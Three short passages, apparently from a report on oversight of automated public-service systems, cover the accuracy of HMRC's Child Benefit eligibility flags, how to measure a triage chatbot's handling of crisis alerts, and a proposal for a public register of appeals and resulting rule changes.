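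The measured accuracy of the flags also depends on which cases are counted. HMRC found that 61% of the people it investigated in the Child Benefit pilot were ineligible, but the National Audit Office puts the figure at 54% of matches, compared with 38% in the first rollout. The total behind the 54% apparently includes families whom staff had cleared before opening an enquiry. That makes it the better measure of the flags, because it counts the errors staff caught as well as those they missed.

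For a triage chatbot, the most important figures are how long staff take to acknowledge a crisis alert, especially at night, and how often the chatbot failed to flag someone whom clinicians later found to be in danger. Satisfaction surveys can't measure either. A service could also have testers try the route at three in the morning, with the crisis team's knowledge, and record whether anyone answers.

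Abiri wants authorities to publish a register of appeals, their outcomes and the rule changes that resulted. The register, with personal details removed, would let outsiders see whether the same fault kept recurring. If 200 families win their appeals because their flights were cancelled, the authority should change how it uses airline bookings before more families have to appeal.
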